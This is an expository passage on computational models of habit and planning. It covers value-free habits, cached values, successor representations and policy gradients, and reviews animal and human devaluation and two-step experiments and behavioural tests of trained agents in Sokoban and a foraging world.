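The main argument for identifying habits with cached values is that both are insensitive to devaluation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because any mechanism that ignores outcomes, even one that stores no values, is also insensitive to devaluation.

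### Habit as repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built such a mechanism. They returned to an older view in psychology, on which a stimulus triggers a habit directly and the animal doesn't evaluate what will follow. In their model, each action in each situation has a habit strength *H*, which moves towards 1 when the agent takes the action and towards 0 when it does something else:

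*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + α(1 − *H*(*s*, *a*)) for the action it took

*H*(*s*, *b*) ← *H*(*s*, *b*) + α(0 − *H*(*s*, *b*)) for every other action *b*

Here α is a learning rate, and reward does not appear in either line. Over time, each habit strength settles near the proportion of times the agent takes that action. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, calls the difference in brackets an action prediction error. It is large when the agent does something unusual for the situation, whereas δ is large when the reward is unusual.

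An agent with only this rule would repeat whatever it happened to do first. The model therefore includes a goal-directed controller, which estimates the value *Q* of each action, and an arbiter, which combines the two. Leaving out scaling constants, the overall drive towards an action is

*D*(*s*, *a*) = *wH*(*s*, *a*) + (1 − *w*)*Q*(*s*, *a*)

and the agent tends to take the action with the largest *D*. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when habit strengths clearly favour one action, and lower when the actions clearly differ in what they lead to. In Daw and colleagues' model, by contrast, the choice of system depends on which one is likely to be more accurate, and a habit strength can't be accurate or inaccurate because it doesn't estimate anything.

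Repetition strengthens a habit whichever controller produced the action, so an agent can begin by choosing an action for its results and end up doing it out of habit. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a book chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, shows this by simulating an earlier version of the model. At first, action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, and after 1,000 trials these reward rates swapped. The goal-directed controller soon gave B the higher value, but the habit kept favouring A until long after the swap, when the agent had begun to choose B more consistently. The weight on the goal-directed controller fell gradually as the habit grew, and rose again after the swap.

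Daw and colleagues classify cached values as habitual and tree search as goal-directed. Miller and colleagues instead classify both as goal-directed, because both select actions by expected reward, while a habit in their account involves no expectation of reward.

*Habits without values* accounts for insensitivity to devaluation as well as the older model does. It also covers cases where an action no longer affects whether the reward arrives, and how reward schedules affect the speed of habit formation. It explains why people and animals often repeat their previous choice whether or not it was rewarded, which an agent that only compares values has no built-in tendency to do. Experiments on people give the model some support. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that frequent choices strengthened habits largely independently of value-based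 measures, and *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports modelling evidence that repetition alone builds habits.

The same chapter describes another proposal without values, by Friston and colleagues, which distinguishes habitual from goal-directed action mainly by whether the agent uses beliefs about its situation. Their simulated agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze, with a reward in the left or right arm and a coloured cue at the bottom showing which. While the agent is unsure where the reward is, it visits the cue first. After about 20 trials with the reward in the same place, it is confident enough to go straight there. Meanwhile, it learns which moves it usually makes by observing its own behaviour, and it can then make those moves without consulting its beliefs. As in Miller and colleagues' model, the habit copies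 earlier goal-directed behaviour and does not respond to devaluation.

### Emptying the room on the left

After the left room of the two-door maze is devalued from 10 to 0, the models predict that an agent that searches will go right on its next choice.

A cached-value learner still stores a value of 10 for the left door and 4 for the right. Suppose it always chooses the door with the larger value and, after each trip, updates that door's value toward the trip's total reward with a learning rate of 0.1. Each trip to the empty room then reduces the left door's value by a tenth, first to 9, then to 8.1, and so on. After eight trips the value is 10 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 4.3, still above 4. After nine it is 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.9, so the agent goes right on its tenth choice.

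A learner that strictly follows the step-by-step Q-learning rule takes longer, because it corrects the door's value using the passage's stored value, which is also out of date. Even if time in the room has already brought the room's value down to 0, the door's value after *n* trips is 0.9ⁿ⁻¹(9 + *n*), which does not fall below 4 until the twentieth trip. Two learners with the same learning rate can therefore differ by a factor of two in how long they persist, so the number of repeated choices alone is not a good measure of how habitual an agent is.

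A value-free habit never weakens because of the empty room. If the habit strength for the left door is 0.9, one more trip raises it to 0.91 and another to 0.919. Whether the agent keeps going left depends on the goal-directed controller and the weight *w*. Suppose this controller already knows about the change, and dividing rewards by 10 puts them on the same scale as habit strengths. Its values are then 0 for left and 0.4 for right, while the habit strengths are 0.9 and 0.1:

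*D*(left) = 0.9*w*

*D*(right) = 0.1*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*)

The agent goes left whenever *w* is greater than one third, even though one of its controllers correctly values the left room at zero. If *w* is smaller, the agent goes right, and each trip to the right weakens the old habit. With a habit learning rate of 0.1, the left strength falls below one half after six trips, and the habit then also favours the right door.

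None of these calculations applies to a neural network with frozen weights. If the network always went left before the room was emptied, and neither its input nor its memory reflects the change, it will keep going left however many times it reaches the empty room. The same would be true of a frozen network that searched internally, because its model of the maze would still contain a room worth 10.

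### Storing where an action leads

The agent that can pass outcome devaluation without planning, because it stores expected future states separately from their rewards, has what researchers call a successor representation. For each pair of states, it contains the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit state *s̃* after starting in state *s*:

*M*(*s*, *s̃*) = 𝔼[number of future visits to *s̃*, each discounted by how far away it is]

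The agent can learn these numbers in the same way as cached values. After each step, it compares its old forecast for the state it left with what happened, plus its forecast for the state it reached. There is one error for every possible future state, where Q-learning has only a single error. The forecasts and the list of rewards together give the value of a state:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s̃*)*R*(*s̃*)

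Forecasts for actions work the same way. In the maze, the forecast for the left door is one visit to the left room and none to the right room, and the forecast for the right door is the reverse. Before the change, the left door is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. When the agent finds the left room empty, it changes one entry in its list of rewards from 10 to 0, and the left door's value becomes 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0. The right door is still worth 4, so the agent switches to it at once, as a planner would, but without simulating anything.

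Transition revaluation, which swaps where the passages lead, gives a different result. When the agent starts in the passages, it corrects its forecasts for the passages but not for the doors. Its forecast for the left door still includes one visit to the room worth 10, so the agent goes left and gets 4.

The agent may keep choosing the left door forever. If it corrects the left door's forecast by a tenth after each complete trip, the door's value after *n* trips is 4 + 6 × 0.9ⁿ. This approaches 4 but always stays above it, while the right door's value remains 4. An agent that always takes the larger value therefore never tries the right door, even though it now leads to 10. A cached-value learner has the same problem. If either agent tries the right door once, that door's value rises to 4.6, and the agent switches permanently once it has made 22 trips to the left. How quickly such agents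 recover from a change of route depends heavily on how often they explore.

A successor representation can also fail when only rewards change, because its forecasts are based on the agent's old policy. Carvalho and colleagues show this dependence in a small grid, where the expected number of visits to one square is 0.16 for an agent wandering at random and 0.66 for an agent taking the shortest route to a goal. For the second agent, squares off the route have a forecast of zero. In the maze, suppose the left passage had a side room that the agent always walked past. The agent then learns, from inside each room, that the left room is empty and that the side room is now worth 20. Its forecast for the left door contains no visits to the side room, so the door's value is 1 × 0 + 0 × 20 = 0, and the agent goes right for 4, whereas a planner would find the 20.

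### Learning without stored values

Policy-gradient learning is the technical name for adjusting the policy directly, without using values to choose actions. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected return. The simplest version, REINFORCE, waits until the end of a trip. For every action on the trip, it then changes the parameters θ in proportion to

∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) × *R*ₜ

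The first factor is the direction that makes the action more probable, and *R*ₜ is the total discounted reward that followed it.

Suppose the maze agent has one score for each door, the scores start equal, and the step size is 0.01. A trip through the left door earns 10, which raises the left score by 0.05 and lowers the right one by the same amount. The probability of going left increases from 50% to about 52.5%. If the agent had gone right and earned 4, the probability of going right would have increased to only 51%. Over many trips, these small differences add up to a strong preference for the left door. Neither score in the final policy is an estimate of reward.

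Several researchers have recommended policy-gradient models of behaviour as a way to avoid values, partly because the evidence that brains represent values is disputed. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that this doesn't work. A policy-gradient agent can act without values but needs them to learn, because its learning rule has to measure how successful an action was. In the policy gradient theorem, the action's value *Q* appears where REINFORCE uses the return *R*ₜ, so *R*ₜ is an estimate of *Q* from a single episode.

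They point out that immediate reward cannot generally replace *R*ₜ. Walking through either door in the maze earns no immediate reward, so a rule based on it would never change the doors' scores. The replacement works in tasks where each choice produces its reward at once and has no later effects, such as choosing among slot machines. Many experiments on behaviour use such tasks, and Fox and Loewenstein think this may have made policy-gradient learning look more independent of value than it is.

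Fox and Loewenstein describe value in a policy-gradient agent as "volatile" because the agent estimates it, uses it for an update and discards it. A value-based agent keeps its values and derives a policy from them each time it acts. It can also learn after every step, while an agent using REINFORCE has to remember the whole episode. Policy-gradient models may have fewer parameters to fit to experimental data, but Fox and Loewenstein argue that this doesn't make them simpler overall.

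One can object that a single total from one trip is a very thin representation of value, because the agent adds up what it received but doesn't predict what it will receive next time. Fox and Loewenstein's argument is more convincing if "the agent" means the entire learning algorithm. They think psychologists should understand the models this way, since an animal in an experiment is still learning. The argument is weaker for a trained network with frozen weights, which no longer has a learning algorithm. Value explains why the network has the parameters it does, but the network need not represent value when it acts.

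Under REINFORCE, visiting the emptied room also does not make the agent less likely to go left. Each visit earns 0, and multiplying by 0 leaves the parameters unchanged. The agent's preference changes only on the rare trips when it goes right and earns 4. Engineers usually avoid this by subtracting an average of past returns from *R*ₜ. An empty room then counts as 10 worse than usual, so the agent becomes less likely to go left. But that average is a stored estimate of value, so this version supports Fox and Loewenstein's argument better than plain REINFORCE does.

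REINFORCE is also closely related to Miller and colleagues' value-free habit rule. If every trip earned a reward of exactly 1, REINFORCE would strengthen whichever action the agent had just taken, by an amount that shrinks as the action becomes more probable. The habit rule changes habit strengths in the same way. Policy-gradient learning would therefore produce roughly this kind of habit if it ignored how well each trip went.

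Fox and Loewenstein attribute the role of value to how the task is defined. Standard reinforcement learning defines success as maximizing the expected sum of discounted rewards, so every method has to estimate that sum somehow. If an animal discounts the future differently or cares about risk, a value function in the usual sense may not exist. Policy-gradient learning could still work if the agent can judge how good a whole trip was.

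### From tables to deep networks

The maze calculations treat each number as a separate entry in a table. A deep network uses the same parameters for all situations, so a correction made at the left door can change what it does at doors it has not yet encountered. "Cached" is also a less accurate word for a deep network's values, because the network calculates them afresh from its input every time. A network trained by Q-learning may output 10 for the left door, but if its input is a picture of the whole maze, that output could depend on what is in the room and might drop as soon as the picture shows the room empty.

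The successor representation similarly has to change when the states are camera images, because a list with an entry for every possible state is impractical. Designers instead use successor features, which predict how often the agent will encounter certain features, such as food or an open door. The training method also does not determine how the network's layers compute this prediction.

A value-free learning rule can produce a network that behaves like a planner. In Miller and colleagues' model, the habit system copies actions that the goal-directed controller chose. A large network trained to copy a planner's actions across thousands of mazes would also learn from repetition alone, with no reward in its update rule. It might learn amortised planning, or it might learn to trace routes through the picture of the maze, since that would reproduce the planner's choices in new mazes too.

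A learning rule changes parameters only in response to errors. Once a Q-learning network predicts the right value for every maze in its training set, the error δ is zero and learning stops, whether the network computes the values by recognising pictures or by following the passages to the rooms.

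## Experiments on animals and people

The models of habit above are meant to explain why animals and people sometimes keep repeating an action after its outcome has lost its value. Much of the evidence comes from rats that press levers for food.

### Lever pressing after devaluation

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used outcome devaluation to test whether a rat presses a lever because of the food it expects. They trained rats to press for food, then made them dislike the food by pairing it with illness away from the lever. They then returned the rats to the lever and counted presses. The lever delivered nothing during this test (a condition called extinction), so the rats could not learn from the test itself that pressing now earned something unpleasant.

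After short training, devaluation reduced pressing, which suggests that the rats had been pressing to get the food, but after long training it made little difference. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe Dickinson's theory that training builds two associations, one between the action and its outcome and another between the situation and the action. At first the rat presses because it expects and wants the food. With enough repetition, the sight of the lever can trigger pressing directly, whether or not the rat still wants the food.

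Brain experiments support the idea of two separate processes. When researchers disabled the middle part of rodents' dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, lever pressing became insensitive to devaluation. When they disabled the outer part, habitual pressing became sensitive again. Watson and colleagues also describe mice that pressed a lever in essentially the same way for the same pellet in two settings, but were goal-directed in one and habitual in the other.

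Some experimenters use two levers that deliver different foods and devalue only one of the foods. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) explains that this controls for general changes in motivation, because a rat that has become less hungry should press both levers less. But rats trained this way tend to remain sensitive to devaluation, however long they train, so the design is poor at producing habits. Researchers who want habits usually train a single action instead. They often reward it on an interval schedule, where a press earns food only after some time has passed, because habits form more slowly when the reward depends on the number of presses.

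### Other reasons for failing the test

Watson and colleagues point out that a rat may keep pressing a lever after devaluation for reasons other than habit. It may be confused, may never have learned which action produces which food, or may be trying things out because the food has stopped coming. Researchers usually infer a habit from the absence of goal-directed behaviour, because it is hard to show directly that the lever itself triggers the press.

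Inferring a habit from the lack of a significant difference between two conditions is also statistically weak, because experiments with few animals often miss a real difference. Rats gradually stop pressing in extinction, so the gap in pressing between valued and devalued food is often largest in the first few minutes. An experimenter who counts presses over a longer period is more likely to find no difference and report a habit.

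Group averages can also hide habits. In an experiment on people by Pool and others, about a third of participants responded more for the food that had kept its value, while the rest responded about equally for both foods. The group still showed a significant difference, so judging by the average, everyone would have seemed goal-directed. Long training is supposed to be the main cause of habits, but in some experiments on people it has failed to produce them.

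Different tests of habit may not measure the same thing. Nebe and colleagues gave people six tasks that researchers use to measure habit and found that most correlations between the tasks were near zero or negative.

### The two-step task

An animal can take a devaluation test only a few times before extinction weakens its responses. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and others introduced a task that provides evidence on every trial. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the original version. A participant first chooses between two options, say left and right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a yellow screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own probability of paying money. These probabilities drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the participant must track which options are currently good and how to reach them.

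The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses left, unexpectedly reaches the yellow screen and wins money there. A model-free learner credits the win to choosing left, so it becomes more likely to choose left again. A model-based learner concludes that the yellow screen is good and becomes more likely to choose right, because right usually leads there.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
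|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

The model-free column describes a learner in which the reward directly changes the value of the first choice. A learner that passes value back one step at a time, like the Q-learning agent in the maze, shows a more complicated pattern. People usually show a mixture of the two columns. They repeat rewarded choices more often overall, but the effect of a reward also depends on how they reached it. Many researchers concluded from this that people combine planning with model-free learning.

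The original task gives people little reason to plan. Akam and colleagues simulated both learners with their best settings and found that the planner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. People may plan anyway because the experimenter has told them how the task works, but animals are less likely to. To make planning worthwhile, Akam and colleagues studied a simpler version. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, and each screen had only one option. One screen gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swapped. Here the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

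### Habits that look like planning

The simpler version created a new problem, because a model-free agent that ignored transitions now produced results that depended on them, as if it were planning. When the agent strongly preferred one option, that option was usually the correct one. Correct choices lead more often to a common transition with a reward, or to a rare transition without one, so trials with these outcomes tended to come from periods when the agent already had a strong preference. That preference made the agent repeat its choice, whichever transition had occurred. Akam and colleagues could remove the error by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct.

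This correction does not work for an agent that has learned a cleverer habit. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that used the location of the last reward as a cue. It learned four rules:

- after a reward on the green screen, choose left;
- after a reward on the yellow screen, choose right;
- after no reward on the green screen, choose right;
- after no reward on the yellow screen, choose left.

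If this agent goes left, lands on yellow by chance and wins, it chooses right next time, just as a planner would. But it has no representation of where left and right lead. It learned its rules by model-free reinforcement, and the rules stay the same when the better screen changes. One way to detect such an agent is to test whether its choices depend only on the last trial, since a planner's choices depend on several earlier trials.

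Akam and colleagues also simulated an agent that was harder to detect. After every trial, it updated its estimate of the probability that green was currently the better screen. It chose left if green was probably better and right if yellow was. Like the planner, this agent drew on several past trials, and it earned about as much, so both analyses gave nearly the same results for the two agents. Fitting each strategy to the simulated choices did distinguish the two agents. However, that comparison included the strategy that had produced the choices, and a researcher studying an animal can't be sure of including the right one.

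An experimenter could also swap the options so that left usually led to yellow. Both of these agents would keep choosing left when green was better, until further training changed their rules, whereas a planner could adapt as soon as it learned about the swap. This procedure, called transition revaluation, tests for planning more directly than the usual analysis of repeated choices.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a planner with a wrong model of the task can look model-free. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the example of a participant who thinks that a rare transition from left leads to a different place than a common transition from right. After a rare transition from left ends in a win, this participant has no reason to switch to right. In the extreme case, someone could plan using the belief that repeating rewarded choices earns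 more money, and their choices in this task would be indistinguishable from a model-free learner's. Morris and Cushman doubt that wrong models explain all such behaviour, because people look more model-free when they are mentally busy or have less money at stake, and a wrong model does not obviously take less effort to use than a correct one.

### Automatic evaluations

Participants' assumptions also seem to have affected the evidence on whether fast responses are model-free. In 2019, Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji reported that transition revaluation changed people's deliberate choices but not their automatic evaluations, the likes and dislikes that come to mind at once. This fitted the common view that automatic responses come from cached values and only deliberate ones use a model. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) later challenged that interpretation in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative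 processing*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,572 participants in total.

The first experiment, with 751 participants, repeated the earlier design. Participants chose between two fictional groups of people, the Niffians and the Laapians. One group always led to a certain shape and then to a gain of 5 points, while the other led to a different shape and a loss of 5 points. Some participants then watched the shapes lead to the opposite results, without seeing the groups. They could combine this with what they had learned before to work out that the losing group would now earn points.

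To measure automatic evaluations, Melnikoff and Kurdi used the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort names and words as quickly as possible using two keys. If they like the Niffians, they should be faster when Niffian names share a key with good words than when they share one with bad words. As in the earlier study, the reversal had almost no effect on this test. Participants who saw it differed from those who did not by only 0.04 standard deviations, and in the opposite direction to the one expected if the reversal had worked.

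But the reversal did not change participants' deliberate feelings about the groups either. When Melnikoff and Kurdi asked how warmly people felt towards each group, the answers favoured the original winners equally in both conditions. The earlier study could not show this because it measured choices, and participants had to pick the group that would earn points, whichever one they liked. If a change does not affect the feelings people report when they have time to think, its failure to affect automatic evaluations is poor evidence that those evaluations are model-free.

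Melnikoff and Kurdi think participants had come to see the winning group as morally better. The group was absent when the meaning of the shapes changed, so the change gave participants no reason to think worse of it. Participants rated the original winners as slightly more moral, and those who did so more strongly also tended to like them more on both measures. However, the average moral difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, and in a Bayesian analysis, the data were about equally likely with or without a difference. The moral explanation is therefore less certain than the flaw in the comparison.

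In the second experiment, with 989 participants, Melnikoff and Kurdi replaced the groups with objects that nobody would judge morally. Participants tried to grow a piglet by putting either pinecones or seeds into a machine. One fuel produced food and the other produced water. Either food or water made the piglet grow, and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds, participants learned that there would be a second game. For some, nothing changed. Others learned that the smallest piglet would now win, and a third set learned that food and water now had the opposite effects. Either change made the formerly worse fuel the better one, but participants did not see or choose any fuel while learning about it.

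The third experiment, with 832 participants, used the same game but a different measure, the Affect Misattribution Procedure. A picture of a pinecone or a seed appeared for 75 milliseconds, followed shortly by an abstract painting. Participants tried to ignore the first picture and say whether the painting was pleasant. People tend to transfer their feelings about the first picture to the painting, so their answers indicate how they feel about the pictured fuel.

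| Average preference for the originally better fuel | No change | New goal | New effects of food and water | Variance explained by condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, deliberate rating | 24.56 | 8.88 | 5.77 | 7% |
| Experiment 2, Implicit Association Test | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 3% |
| Experiment 3, deliberate rating | 29.25 | 7.68 | 11.39 | 7% |
| Experiment 3, Affect Misattribution Procedure | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 5% |

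Changing the effects of food and water reduced participants' automatic preference by a little over a third of a standard deviation in the second experiment and by about half a standard deviation in the third. A purely model-free learner would have kept its preference, because it had no new experience with the fuels. A learner using a successor representation would have responded to the new goal but not to the new effects, whereas participants responded about equally to both.

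The Implicit Association Test partly measures deliberate control, so Melnikoff and Kurdi also used participants' errors to separate automatic from controlled processes. The changes affected only the automatic processes. This analysis was exploratory, but the third experiment supports its result with a test that does not require people to sort the fuels.

None of the participants' preferences reversed, although a perfect planner's would have. The automatic preference shrank in the second experiment and essentially disappeared in the third. Automatic evaluations may therefore reflect both model-based and model-free influences, or participants may not have fully updated their models.

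Melnikoff and Kurdi also note that a busy working memory (the short-term store for information in use) can disrupt automatic processes. For example, reading a colour word normally interferes with naming the colour of its ink, and memory load can remove this interference. This is their reply to some researchers' older argument that model-based processes can't be automatic because stress and memory load make people's choices look less model-based.

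The results count against equating fast with model-free, but they don't establish that people simulate outcomes at the moment of evaluation. Melnikoff and Kurdi suggest that participants may have used background planning, updating a stored value for each fuel while learning about the second game, but they did not test this. The experiments also measured only evaluations, and people may control skilled movements, such as returning a tennis serve, quite differently.

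### Working memory and repetition

Results from simple learning tasks with no second step also raise doubts about the role of cached values. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. In the basic task, participants see pictures, such as a cat or an elephant, and learn which of three keys goes with each, with feedback after every key press. The number of pictures varies from two to six, and with only two, people can easily keep the answers in working memory.

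Collins examined which errors people made. If the second key is correct for the cat, the first and third keys are both errors. A model-free learner lowers an action's value each time it fails, so someone who learns this way and has tried the first key three times and the third key once should be more likely to try the third again than the first. With few pictures, people avoided the error they had made more often. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that tested that many. Late in learning, participants in two datasets even favoured the error they had made more often.

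Random guessing would not explain this, because people still learned most of the correct answers. A combination of two processes best explained every dataset. One is working memory, which records outcomes immediately but holds little and forgets quickly. The other is slower and strengthens whichever key the person has just pressed for a picture, whether or not it was correct. This slower process is a value-free habit of the kind Miller and colleagues proposed.

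The slow habit process can't learn the task by itself, since it would strengthen mistakes as readily as correct answers. But working memory makes correct answers more frequent, so the habit process strengthens them more. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, the habit process alone performed at chance. When working memory contributed about half of the decision, the habit process developed preferences much like those of a model-free learner. Someone who saw only the finished behaviour could easily conclude that the person had stored the value of each option.

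The same combination fitted best when feedback was sometimes misleading and a correct key earned positive feedback on only 92% or 77% of trials. This unreliable feedback gave people a reason to average over many outcomes, as cached values do. However, this dataset had only 34 participants.

Collins leaves open the possibility that model-free learning of values makes a small contribution, because a model with all three processes could also reproduce the pattern of errors, although it fitted worse. Other experiments test people long after learning, when working memory can no longer help, and their results agree with the standard account. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion related to Collins's from a large dataset of human choices. Successful models needed flexible memories of past events, and gradually updating a single predicted reward was not enough.

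### Evidence for model-free learning

Some behaviour is hard to explain by repetition alone, because it depends on reward even when the reward is uninformative. *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features* reports a task in which people choose cards by pressing keys. The picture on a card predicts reward, but the key does not. People are still more likely to press the same key again after a reward, whereas a value-free habit would strengthen the tendency to press it equally after a win and a loss. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* suggests that people may give credit to every feature that was active when they chose, including features they know to be irrelevant.

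Morris and Cushman defend model-free learning against a different alternative, proposed by Dezfouli and Balleine, in which people plan but sometimes plan whole sequences of actions, such as "tie my shoes", and then carry out the steps automatically. In the two-step task, a participant might choose "left, then left" as a unit and ignore the screen in between. If the sequence ends with a picture of money, the participant learns only that the sequence was rewarded and chooses it again, even if a rare transition led to the reward. This behavior looks model-free, although the participant planned the sequence.

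The explanation works because the final screen is the same for every winning route. In their first experiment, however, Morris and Cushman used rewards from −5 to 5 points and a final screen that identified the route. A planner who saw this screen would know where the points came from and would choose the sequence that usually led there. The 96 participants they analysed still tended to repeat their first choice after a high reward, regardless of the transition. Participants also used action sequences, often repeating both steps of a rewarded sequence even when the middle screen had changed, and responding faster when they did so.

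The second experiment, with 197 participants in the analysis, added a red screen. Each first choice led to it 20% of the time, so a planner should ignore earnings from that screen when making the next first choice. But participants were more likely to repeat their first choice after earning more there. Their use of action sequences did not show this effect. Morris and Cushman conclude that people planned which sequences to use, while model-free learning influenced their individual actions.

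The conclusion depends on what participants believed. Someone who thought that the last choice was now more likely to lead to the red screen would have had reason to consider its reward. Morris and Cushman repeatedly told participants that it was not, and excluded those who said they did not believe this or another important fact about the task. The two experiments also gave different results when complete models were fitted to the choices. In the first, the best model used model-free values for action sequences as well, but a model without sequences fitted almost as well.

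These results conflict with Collins's less than they appear to. Morris and Cushman call a process model-free if it doesn't use information about what actions lead to. Repeating a choice because one remembers that it was well rewarded last time meets this definition, but Collins would attribute it to working memory. The red-screen experiment rules out a perfect planner and a purely value-free habit, but it can't distinguish a slowly learned value from a memory of the previous trial. An experimenter could investigate this by making participants remember more choices at once, as Collins did.

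### Applying the tests to trained networks

Researchers can give a network most of these tests. The two-step task suits an agent with memory and fixed parameters, because rewards can arrive in its input and influence later choices without further training. But a network trained on the task for millions of trials could easily have learned a rule like "after a reward on the green screen, choose left", so the usual pattern of planning in its choices would be weak evidence that it plans.

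A failed test is informative only if the subject has registered the change. The 2019 study checked this by asking participants to choose the group that would earn points. A network might still go left after being shown a picture of the two-door maze with the passages swapped. Before concluding that it doesn't plan, a researcher could start it inside a passage, let it choose whether to continue, and check whether its behaviour changes.

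Collins's question about people is easier to answer for a network, because its engineers know whether the learning rule used reward. They still don't know what the trained layers compute, and they can't find out from experiments on people. A person's automatic response can reflect a model of the situation, so speed alone is not a good reason to rule out planning in a network, though this is not evidence that any particular network plans.

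## Behavioural tests of trained agents

Trained agents are in some ways easier to test than animals. A rat remembers its last devaluation test, but an experimenter can reset a network, or copy it and change the maze for only one of the copies. Several groups have tested whether agents that learned without a model behave as though they plan.

### Thinking time in a box-pushing puzzle

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Other researchers had built networks whose structure mirrors a planning algorithm, but this one used only standard components, to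 see whether planning would emerge without that structure.

The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network keeps a memory for each part of the board and updates it several times before every move. The version that worked best runs three layers three times each, so nine layers of computation precede each move. The network uses no outside search program, so its moves are still reflexive.

Guez and colleagues used an agent's behaviour to judge whether it plans, because they questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. In their view, an agent that plans should handle unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. They tested the first of these by comparing the DRC with other networks on new levels with four boxes on a ten-by-ten board.

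| Network | Planning structure built in | Levels solved after 20 million training steps | Levels solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 80% | 99% |
| Residual network | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Forward simulation | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

The DRC also did well after training on small sets of levels, and on harder problems than those it had trained on, especially when the network was larger.

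These scores are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. The residual network, which is deep but has no memory, solved 96% of the levels, while the networks with a planning structure did much worse. This could be because ordinary layers can learn to plan, or because an agent can solve most Sokoban levels without planning.

Giving the agent extra thinking time is a more specific test. The experimenter shows the agent the opening position several times and ignores the moves it chooses, so the board stays the same while the network keeps updating its memory. Guez and colleagues found that the agent then solved considerably more levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 4.7% gain from six thinking steps, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels where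 placing the first box too soon can block the rest, the agent normally pushed that box onto its target about four steps too early, but six thinking steps prevented this mistake.

Extra time usually improves a search program's answer and would not change a lookup table's, but it could also help a network that doesn't plan. The network's memory is empty when a level begins, and the first few updates may just fill it. Each layer combines information mainly from neighbouring squares, so a wall on the far side of the board may take several updates to affect the decision. Once information from the whole board can affect the decision, the network could choose better moves without comparing possible futures.

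Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the agent with A*, a standard search program. The number of positions that A* had to examine on a level did not predict how much the agent gained from thinking time. This suggests that the agent doesn't search as A* does, though it could search in some other way.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks whether a model-free agent plans or relies on complex learned heuristics. A simple heuristic would be never to push a box into a corner that has no target. Hundreds of such rules might solve most levels, and more time might let the network apply more of them. Researchers have since found a representation of future box movements inside the network, which they could not have established from its scores.

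### Foraging in an unfamiliar world

Unlike a Sokoban player, an animal looking for food usually can't see its whole environment. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in this situation, using a simulated world called ForageWorld. Each arena is a new random grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired and avoid predators. Eating reduces the number of cows in a patch, so the agent has to move on and come back later. At each step it receives a reward of 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half of their maximum, and 0.2 less for each one that is below.

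The agent was a recurrent network with 512 memory units, trained with a standard model-free algorithm for three billion steps. In some experiments, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained it to report its position relative to its starting point. They then froze the network and observed it in new arenas, using methods from animal behaviour research. They mapped its paths, sorted its movements into short-, medium- and long-range travel, and used a regression to find which features of a food patch made the agent return to it.

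The agent first explored in widening loops around its starting point, much as ants and bees do when they search. It then took direct routes back to patches it had found. Mice in an unfamiliar maze make a similar switch. The agent tended to return to patches where it had seen more cows, eaten less and met fewer predators. An agent without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Someone who looked only at rewards would have missed some of this. Early in training, agents mostly stayed near the start. After about 20,000 training rounds, they abruptly began to travel further and to balance food against water, a change that only partly showed in their reward curves. Agents that could see only what was in front of them ended up with similar scores to the others, but they searched noticeably differently.

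Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the behaviour as planning-like, and the behaviour shows that the agent uses memory to decide where to go. It is less clear whether the agent compares possible journeys. The regression treats a patch as chosen 50 steps before the agent eats there, so a patch found by luck would also count as a choice. A rule such as "when hungry, head for the last place with many cows and no predators" would produce similar preferences. Blocking a familiar route would be a better test, because an agent that follows a remembered direction would walk up to the obstacle, while an agent that simulates the journey could take a different route from the start.

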